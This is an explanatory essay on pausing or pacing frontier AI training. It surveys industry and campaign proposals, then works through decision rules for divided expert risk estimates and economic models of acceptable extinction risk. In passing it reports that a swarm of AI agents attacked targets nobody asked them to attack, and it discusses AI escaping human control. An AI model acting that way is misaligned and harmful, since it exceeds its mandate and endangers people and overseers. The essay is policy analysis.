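# Pausing frontier AI training when experts disagree about the risk and delay has a cost

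## What would a pause on frontier AI be, and what would it cost?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them by training networks of artificial neurons on vast amounts of data. Training uses many thousands of chips and takes weeks or months, and the resulting network can write, program and carry out long tasks with little help. A pause is a temporary stop to training systems more capable than today's strongest. People could go on using the models they already have.

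Supporters of a pause fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control or give someone the means to kill on an enormous scale. Many of the people who build these systems share that fear, and a pause might give researchers time to find out how to prevent such outcomes. Opponents object that a pause would also delay the benefits the same people hope AI will bring, such as curing diseases and making everyone richer.

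Proposals differ most in how the stop ends. A fixed pause ends on a set date, a moratorium has no set end, and a conditional stop ends once someone shows that a condition has been met, for instance that safeguards work. Pacing slows development without stopping it, by limiting how fast companies may develop AI or what they may use to speed it up. Newspapers and campaigners call all of these a "pause", even though a six-week delay at one company and a worldwide ban lasting decades have very different downsides.

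### The proposals and their terms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time on shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily, but no leading laboratory stopped.

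Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants the industry to slow down, but he still thinks the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, the value of a pause depends on its timing as well as its length.

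Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for far more in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that a superintelligence, an AI well beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. They want an international ban on work towards superintelligence, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips to enforce it. They give no end date, so the ban would be a moratorium.

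The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, sets a condition for lifting its ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares set none. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Training below that level could continue, though nobody can say in advance which training run would cross the line. Nobody can say how long the condition would take to meet, either. It could take five years, or it might never be met, in which case the conditional stop would amount to a moratorium.

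Employees of the AI companies have made a more cautious request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on July 28, 2026, now lists 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They worry that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them, but it would not itself stop any AI development. The signatories want the effort to be international because they believe no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals press on.

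The companies have not offered an actual schedule, but the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published one in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with superintelligence arriving only in 2040. The plan paces development by a target date instead of a condition. Several companies in several countries would keep scaling up, slowly and in the open, and would publish everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The last stretch before superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

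A treaty of that kind may be a long way off, and the same group has worked out what the United States could do alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including the ones that companies keep for internal use. Regulators could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running finished models for customers. It would end once rules that let training resume safely were ready.
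- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. Those figures would leave 5 percent for everything else, including making models more capable.
- A limit on which models may do AI research. The group's best guess is that a company should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
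- A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate and the government would enforce, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling would be ideal if a government could run it well, but they warn that its subjectivity leaves it open to incompetence or abuse. Even at their example ceiling of 1 percent a month, a company could accumulate a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114).

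Amodei's September essay makes a similar proposal. Two developments had changed Amodei's mind over the summer. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Pacing in this plan means taking adequate time over safety, and "does not mean halting model training". Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication, as Berkowitz (2026) reported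 in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei gave the most concrete number in a second essay, on November 30. He asked Congress for a law with several parts, including what VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe as a 60- to 90-day pause before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This is not a pause in the stricter sense, because training continues and companies can still use older models to help with it. Each wait ends after a fixed time, and the next frontier model starts another. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Reuters, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed the gap to commercial pressure. Lifland and colleagues' nine months is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's two weeks, so agreeing to use this kind of wait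 still leaves wide disagreement about its length.

Anthropic has also done something closer to a real pause, on a small scale. It delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if, in its own judgment, it has not made enough progress by January. During the delay, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This gives some idea of how a developer could use a pause, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show whether, or by how much, the chance of catastrophe fell.

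On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a conditional scheme. As VandeHei and Allen summarise it, the companies would share limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and each would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. A company that could do so might barely slow down, but one that couldn't would have to wait indefinitely.

### Who objects, and why

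Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and people can build it safely. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

President Trump's objection is about the race with China. The day after Amodei's first essay, Trump played down calls for the government to step in, and said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. If the winner does get everything, even a short delay could leave the United States with nothing. Trump's answer to the safety worries was a one-page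 accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", meaning that no law enforces it. Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

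David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects to the rules themselves and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The argument is that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but the many small makers of custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen contrast this with safety advocates' long-standing worry that small models are dangerous too, especially those anyone can download and alter. They also note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

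China's government raised a different objection. The September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the reply. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the ministry called on all parties to work together. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently asked for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, so the dispute is more about who would lead during a slowdown than about caution itself. It is still a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan, because the last step needs China's agreement and the plan sets out to keep China behind.

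Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. Lifland and colleagues give a reason to think the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone than it might seem. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and, the group says, by stealing American methods, so slower American progress would also slow China. It is uncertain by how much, and a pause that handed the lead to a less careful developer could raise the risk it was meant to lower.

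Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company that is winning the race and heading for a stock market listing should help set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues for more caution than Amodei does. Mowshowitz finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful engineering and a moderate slowdown can make the risks very small. A few months of delay may provide most of the achievable safety benefit if that assumption is true, but may provide very little if it is false.

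### What delay forgoes

The largest loss from a pause would be the lives that advanced AI would have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written on the best time to launch superintelligence, uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. At that rate, about 31 million people die in six months and about 620 million in ten years. Most of those people would die whether or not AI research went ahead, so these totals are larger than the loss from a pause. If advanced AI would eventually halve the death rate, and a six-month pause delayed everything by six months, the pause would lead to about 15 million additional deaths. If AI would cut the death rate by a tenth, the figure would be about 3 million. These deaths could come well after the pause, in the six months between when the cures would have arrived and when they did.

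AI would save lives mainly through medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He runs an AI company, so his forecast deserves some discount. But even a steeply discounted forecast would mean many lives saved, because so many people die each year.

A pause could also delay faster economic growth. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would raise the growth of the world economy from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. A one-year delay would replace one year of 10 percent growth with one of 2 percent, leaving output about 7 percent lower in every later year than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasts. The value of that loss depends on how much extra income benefits people who are already getting rich quickly.

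Some of AI's benefits would continue during a pause, because existing models would stay in use. Under the simplest of Lifland and colleagues' options, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, and present-day AI might spread faster than before. Pacing would sacrifice even fewer benefits, because a 90-day wait delays each new generation of models by at most 90 days, although the delays add up over the generations.

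### Credence, expected value and credal sets

Weighing these losses against a lower chance of catastrophe requires credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow should value a ticket that pays $10 if it rains at about $3. Weather forecasters can check their credences against thousands of past days, but nobody has such a record for p, the probability that launching advanced AI now causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Experts' figures for risks of this kind run from a small fraction of 1 percent to near certainty. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since what developers do changes the odds. This is a fair objection, and one can address it by asking for two credences, one for catastrophe if the launch happens now and one for catastrophe if it happens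 after a pause.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a successful launch now is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and launching now has a probability p of catastrophe. Suppose also that a pause halves that probability, but the delay lowers the value of success to 97. If p is 10 percent, launching now has an expected value of 90 and pausing has 95 percent of 97, or about 92, so pausing is better. If p is 2 percent, launching now has an expected value of 98 and pausing has about 96, so launching now is better. The two options tie when p is a little under 6 percent. This is the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which pausing has the higher expected value.

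A credal set is the set of probability distributions that someone takes seriously at once, here those of different experts. Suppose two experts accept every number in the example except p, which one puts at 2 percent and the other at 10 percent. The pause is best only on the second expert's estimate. Averaging the two estimates gives 6 percent, which would make the pause best by less than a tenth of a point, but would hide the fact that the first expert should reject it. If the estimates were 10 and 30 percent, the pause would be best on both, and nobody would need to settle which expert was right. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when the distributions in a set favor different options.

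The threshold in the example is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would rise from 6 percent to about 24 percent. The central question is whether a pause is the best option at every risk estimate the experts give or only above some level of risk, and what determines that level if there is one.

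## When is a policy justified across a range of probabilities?

Two experts who put p at 2 percent and 10 percent would make opposite choices about the pause in the last example, and a government that takes both seriously still has to decide whether to pause. The rules for choosing with a credal set all select the same option when it is clearly best on every expert's estimate, but they differ when the experts' estimates favor different options.

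### The rules

Each rule uses the same inputs: a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, a payoff for each option in each state, and a credal set C. For any distribution P in C, let V(a, P) be the expected value of option a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions as their opinion. Philosophers usually use the committee to represent one person's beliefs, but here its members are real experts.

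*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) makes the standard assumption that the choice has no effect on which state comes about. A pause is meant to make catastrophe less likely, so "catastrophe" cannot be a state. A state can instead describe what would happen under each option, such as "a launch now would kill everyone, but a launch after the pause would not". The choice doesn't affect whether that description is true. An expert's probabilities for such states also determine the two credences needed, which are the credence in catastrophe if the launch happens now and the credence in catastrophe if it happens after a pause.

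The most demanding rule accepts option a only if it is best on every distribution:

V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P) for every P in C and every rival b.

Often no option passes this test, as Bradley (2015) points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. An option that does pass is easy to defend in public. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right. They model this by applying the same test to two options at a time.

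Maximality is much weaker. Peter Walley set it out in the 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, and Troffaes gives a nearly identical version. An option is maximal if no single rival beats it on every distribution, which means that:

for every rival b, there is some P in C with V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P).

The probability distribution under which option a does at least as well as one rival can differ from the distribution under which it does at least as well as another. Walley also excludes any option if some rival does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

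Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, proposed a condition that lies between these two, E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation"). Option a is E-admissible if:

there is some P in C with V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P) for every rival b.

An option is E-admissible if at least one expert thinks it is at least as good as every rival. Maximality is a weaker requirement because the expert can be different for each rival.

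Γ-maximin (the first letter is a capital gamma) looks at the lowest expected value that any distribution gives an option, and picks the option for which this is highest:

choose a to maximise the minimum of V(a, P) over all P in C.

Γ-maximin judges each policy by the lowest expected value any expert assigns it, not by its worst possible outcome. Extinction is possible with or without a pause, so a rule based only on the worst possible outcome would rank the two equally. The best-known foundation for Γ-maximin is Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule, for some set of probability distributions. One of the axioms is uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone who is indifferent between two gambles not consider a mixture of them worse than either.

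Minimax regret compares each option with what the decision-maker could have had. An option's regret on a distribution is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option on the same distribution. The rule, in the form Bradley gives for credal sets, is to:

choose a to minimise the maximum, over all P in C, of [the highest V(b, P) of any option b − V(a, P)].

Troffaes proves that, after we discard any option that a rival matches or beats in every state, every option that is E-admissible or chosen by Γ-maximin is also maximal. An option chosen by minimax regret is maximal too, because a rival with a higher expected value on every distribution would have a smaller regret on every distribution.

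If the set contains only one distribution, all these rules reduce to choosing the option with the highest expected value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) note this for maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. This leads to a common mistake in using the word "maximal". On a single expert's distribution, an option is maximal if no other option has a higher expected value, so "maximal" means the same as "optimal". Saying that a pause is "maximal for every expert" can therefore only mean that it is best on every distribution, which is the strongest claim a credal set can support. Maximality in Walley's sense is a relation to the whole set. With two experts and two options, a pause is maximal if either expert thinks it at least as good as continuing, even if the other thinks it much worse.

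### Pausing or continuing

Suppose the only options are to pause and to continue, and the experts disagree only about p. Let D(p) be the expected value of pausing minus that of continuing. Suppose D rises with p and is zero at a threshold t. In the earlier example D(p) = 97(1 − p/2) − 100(1 − p) = 51.5p − 3, which makes t about 5.8 percent. There are then three cases, wherever the threshold lies:

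- If every estimate in the set is above t, D is positive on all of them. Pausing beats continuing on every distribution, so pausing is the only maximal option. It is also best on every distribution.
- If every estimate is below t, D is negative on all of them, and continuing is the only maximal option for the same reason.
- If some estimates are above t and others below it, pausing does worse on the low ones and continuing does worse on the high ones. Neither beats the other on every distribution, so both are maximal.

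In the last case, both options are also E-admissible, since each is optimal under at least one expert's estimate. If an estimate is exactly t, the two options tie, and one tie is enough to make an option maximal.

Only the lowest and highest estimates matter here. If a thousand experts estimated the risk at between 10 and 30 percent, pausing would be the only maximal option, but a single additional estimate of 1 percent would make continuing maximal too. Adding averages of the experts' estimates to the set doesn't change which options are maximal, because an average lies between the extremes.

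Policies have to be compared expert by expert, because comparing their ranges of expected value can hide an agreement. For experts at 10 and 30 percent, launching now is worth between 70 and 90 and pausing between about 82 and 92. The ranges overlap, yet both experts think pausing is better, by about 2 points for the expert at 10 percent and about 12 for the expert at 30 percent. Troffaes calls the comparison of ranges interval dominance and shows that it can keep options that maximality excludes.

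The proof uses only the sign of the advantage, so it also covers experts who disagree about other quantities as well as p. In that case, a single threshold on p may no longer separate those who should favour pausing from those who should favour continuing. The expert who puts p at 10 percent and thinks a pause would halve the risk favours pausing. Someone who puts p at 20 percent but thinks a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk should favour continuing, by 80 to about 79.5.

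Γ-maximin and minimax regret still give an answer when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In the example, both options are worth less as p rises, so the worst case for each is the highest estimate in the set. Γ-maximin therefore selects the option that is better under the most worried expert's estimate.

Minimax regret amounts to acting on the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. The largest regret from continuing is D at the highest estimate, and the largest regret from pausing is −D at the lowest. Since D is linear in p, continuing has the larger regret exactly when D is positive at the midpoint. For estimates of 2 and 10 percent, the regrets are 2.15 for continuing and 1.97 for pausing, so the rule narrowly favours a pause. If the lower estimate were 0 instead of 2 percent, the regret from pausing would rise to 3 and the rule would favour continuing. Γ-maximin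 would favour a pause in both cases.

### A compromise that no expert thinks best

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options when there is a third option. Suppose AI is either safe or unsafe. Going ahead has a value of 10 if AI is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, halting has a value of 0 if it is safe and 10 if it is unsafe, and a short pause has a value of 4 either way. Let q be the probability that AI is unsafe, and suppose the credal set contains every value of q from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value is 10(1 − q) for going ahead, 10q for halting, and 4 for the short pause.

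| Option | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Halt | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Short pause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Coin flip between going ahead and halting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Without the coin flip, the short pause is maximal, because it beats going ahead at q = 0.7 and halting at q = 0.3, so neither rival is better on every distribution. But it isn't optimal on any distribution, because the better of going ahead and halting is worth at least 5 at every q. The short pause is therefore not E-admissible, while going ahead and halting are both E-admissible and maximal. Γ-maximin selects the short pause because its lowest expected value is 4, compared with 3 for each of the others. Minimax regret also selects it, because it gives up at most 3 under any committee member's probability, while going ahead or halting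 could give up 4. Schervish and colleagues use a case with the same structure, with payoffs of 1 and 0, a sure 0.4, and probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

A coin flip between going ahead and halting has an expected value of half of 10(1 − q) plus half of 10q, which is 5 whatever q is. It beats the short pause on every distribution, so the short pause is no longer maximal once the coin flip is available. The coin flip also does better under Γ-maximin and minimax regret. Schervish and colleagues cite a more general result, Walley's theorem that maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the credal set is closed (it includes its end points) and convex (it includes all averages of its members), and the options include every random mixture of one another.

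Troffaes doubts for this reason that an option like the short pause is a good choice. Bradley disagrees, arguing that if the coin flip isn't available, it is odd to fault an option for being worse than the flip. A legislature could toss a coin over AI policy, but it is hard to imagine one doing so, or the public accepting the result. Troffaes's objection still has some force in practice, because it shows how poor a compromise worth 4 is in this example.

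Whether the short pause is justified depends heavily on its value. If that value were below 3, going ahead and halting would each beat it on every distribution. Between 3 and 5, the short pause is maximal, meaning that no single alternative beats it on every distribution, but it isn't optimal on any of them. From 5 upwards it is optimal at even odds, and from 7 upwards it is optimal on every distribution.

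If the short pause is worth 6, whether it is E-admissible depends on which probabilities the set includes. Suppose the set contains only two experts' probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7. Each expert values one of the rivals at 7, so the short pause is not E-admissible. It becomes E-admissible if the set also includes their average, 0.5, because both rivals are worth only 5 at that probability. A credal set is usually defined mathematically to include all averages of its members, but a panel of experts may contain nobody who holds the average view.

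### Objections to rules that leave the choice open

A rule that accepts a policy only if it is best under every probability distribution gives no answer in most hard cases. Its defenders can reply that it identifies the cases where nobody needs to settle whose estimate is right, which is useful to know before a government imposes a policy on people who disagree. Still, Gilboa and colleagues point out that decisions have to be made even when the available reasons don't determine them. If companies are training models and the experts are divided, doing nothing means that training continues. A government that would pause only if all the experts supported it in effect favors continuing, since it did not require unanimity before letting companies continue.

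When there are finitely many options, maximality always permits at least one, but it may permit far too many. Bradley illustrates this with a coin of completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny for certain. Almost everyone would prefer the single-toss bet. But if the coin never lands heads, that bet is worth nothing and the other is worth a penny, so the ten-toss bet is both maximal and E-admissible. In the same way, a very wide range of estimates for AI risk could leave a policy permissible even though it is bad on nearly all of them.

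Bradley answers that maximality is necessary for a good choice but not sufficient. A vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes on a menu has not judged the remaining dishes equally good. On this reading, calling a pause maximal means only that it has not been ruled out, and the same may be true of continuing to train.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that imprecise credences lead to paralysis because they make the options impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that representing such conflicts is one of the reasons for having imprecise credences. It also distinguishes incomparability from a tie, which any small bonus to one option would break. If the experts' estimates are 2 and 10 percent, adding one point to the value of pausing still leaves continuing ahead by about 1 point under the lower estimate, so both options remain maximal. This may represent the disagreement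 accurately, but policymakers would still have to choose between the options.

E-admissibility excludes some options that maximality keeps, and these exclusions can look arbitrary. In the three-option example, the short pause is E-admissible when the only alternative is going ahead, because it is better whenever q is above 0.6, and when the only alternative is halting, because it is better whenever q is below 0.4. When all three options are available, it is no longer E-admissible, because no value of q makes it better than both alternatives. Bradley considers this a fault, on the grounds that an option that is acceptable against each rival separately should be acceptable against both together.

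Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, keeps the requirement that an acceptable option have the highest expected utility on at least one probability distribution. This makes sense if the committee's opinions are the only reasons available, because then nobody has a reason to rank the short pause first. People who still choose the short pause want insurance against error, which requires a different kind of rule.

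Levi suggested a second step, choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case, but Bradley shows that adding an option nobody takes can then switch the choice between two others. With a coin of unknown bias again, a bet that pays £10 on heads and a sure £3 are both E-admissible, and the £3 has the better worst case. If the options also include a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails, one of the two bets is worth more than £3 whatever the bias, so the sure £3 is no longer E-admissible. The £10 bet has the better worst case of the two bets, so it is chosen instead.

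### Objections to rules that always choose

Γ-maximin can let one extreme member of the committee decide everything. In the pausing example, if the most worried expert puts p at 10 percent, the rule gives the same answer whether the others put it at 9 percent or at zero. It also does badly with Bradley's coin, where it picks the ten-toss bet because of the guaranteed penny. Troffaes adds that Γ-maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance, whereas under maximality and E-admissibility the list of acceptable options gets shorter only as the credal set gets smaller.

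One defence of Γ-maximin is that many people choose as it recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Γ-maximin fits both because it compares worst-case chances of winning, which are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". These preferences aren't reasonable just because they are common, but few people who have them feel that they have made a mistake.

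Gilboa and colleagues answer the charge of extremism by noting that the set of probabilities in the 1989 theorem comes from a person's preferences and need not cover the full range the evidence allows. A cautious government could apply Γ-maximin to a smaller set, leaving out estimates it finds poorly supported. This makes the rule less extreme, but the government must then decide whose estimates to exclude. If the policy depends on the highest estimate, excluding one expert can reverse it. Gilboa and colleagues accept that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and compare this judgment to choosing a significance level for a statistical test.

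Minimax regret handles Bradley's coin well. Betting on the single toss can cost at most a penny compared with the alternative, while betting on ten heads can cost almost 70 pence. The rule's weakness is that its choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the three-option example had only two options, going ahead and the short pause. The largest regret would be 1 from going ahead (at q = 0.7, where it is worth 3 and the short pause is worth 4) and 3 from the short pause, so the rule would pick going ahead. If halting is also an option, the largest regret from going ahead rises to 4 and the rule picks the short pause. A campaigner could therefore win a short pause by adding a permanent ban to the options under consideration, even if the rule would never choose the ban.

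Someone who cares about missed opportunities may not mind this, since each new option is another opportunity to miss. It is more awkward for a public decision, because whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

### Decisions in sequence

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that imprecise credences lead to bad results when choices come one after another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet runs from −10 to 15 across the credal set, so maximality permits you to refuse each one. But taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems foolish.

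Elga concluded that no rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed to a kind of rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele argued instead that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both, and that the rule Chandler and the others favour has odd consequences elsewhere. If you know from the start that both bets are coming, you can choose between whole plans. Accepting both then beats refusing both on every distribution, so maximality forbids refusing both.

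Γ-maximin has trouble with sequences of choices too, as Schervish and colleagues note. In the three-option example, it favours the coin flip, with a worst case of 5, over the short pause, with a worst case of 4. But if the coin lands on going ahead, the worst case of following through is only 3. Someone who applies the rule again at that point would take the short pause instead, or ask to flip again.

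A government that reviewed a pause every few months could face the same difficulty. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, maximality permits both starting a pause and ending it early. A government that did both could incur much of the cost of delay and end the pause before the safety work had achieved anything. Comparing whole plans at the outset, including the conditions for ending the pause, would rule out that sequence if another plan did better on every estimate, but the government would benefit only if it kept to its plan.

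## How much extinction risk would justify forgoing advanced AI?

A permanent ban gives up the benefits of advanced AI, while a pause only postpones them. The ban is the simplest case to model because it leaves only two options, launching AI now or never launching it. The result is a threshold, the highest extinction risk at which launching is still worthwhile. Economists' estimates of that threshold range from about one in a million to near certainty. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, how highly people value staying alive, and whether AI would lengthen their lives.

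### Running AI for a limited time

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, begins with a society that can switch AI on and choose how many years, T, to run it. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g a year, and there is a constant hazard rate δ of a catastrophe that kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. A benevolent planner chooses T to maximise:

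e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and being dead has a utility of zero.

Running AI for one more year raises consumption by a proportion g. That adds about g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The extra year also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which is u(c). The planner should stop when the gain has shrunk to the size of the expected loss, which happens when:

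u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. A common estimate of the value of a 40-year-old American's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of perhaps 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year. The rule is therefore to run AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

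If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, which is below 10, so AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. The planner switches AI off when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How rich people are by then depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Jones uses the standard form u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + ln c when γ is 1 (log utility). The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at today's consumption level, normalized to 1.

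With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption, c, is about 55 times today's level. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 57 percent above today's level.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
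| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A planner with log utility would thus accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the hazard were 2 percent a year, g/δ would be 5, below the threshold of 6, and a planner with any of these curvatures would never switch AI on. The cutoff is a hazard of g/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up", and nobody could measure the hazard precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.7 percent.

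On this account, poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, so they would want AI at any extinction risk below 4 percent a year. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse AI if the risk were above about 0.8 percent a year. These figures assume that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) drops that assumption and considers a household that could lose consumption to the owners of AI and cannot insure against the loss. If curvature is high enough, the household would veto AI even if the winners gained enough to compensate everyone who lost.

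Jones's first model also assumes that the economy stops growing once AI is off, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary on Jones's paper, adds 2 percent growth outside the AI period and spreads the risk over time. At near-log utility and a 1 percent hazard, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### A one-time gamble

The second model is closer to the decision about a ban. The planner either launches AI for good or never does, and a launch carries a single immediate probability p of killing everyone. Let U₀ be total welfare without AI and U₁ total welfare after a successful launch. Launching is better if (1 − p)U₁ is greater than U₀, so the risk threshold is:

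p* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

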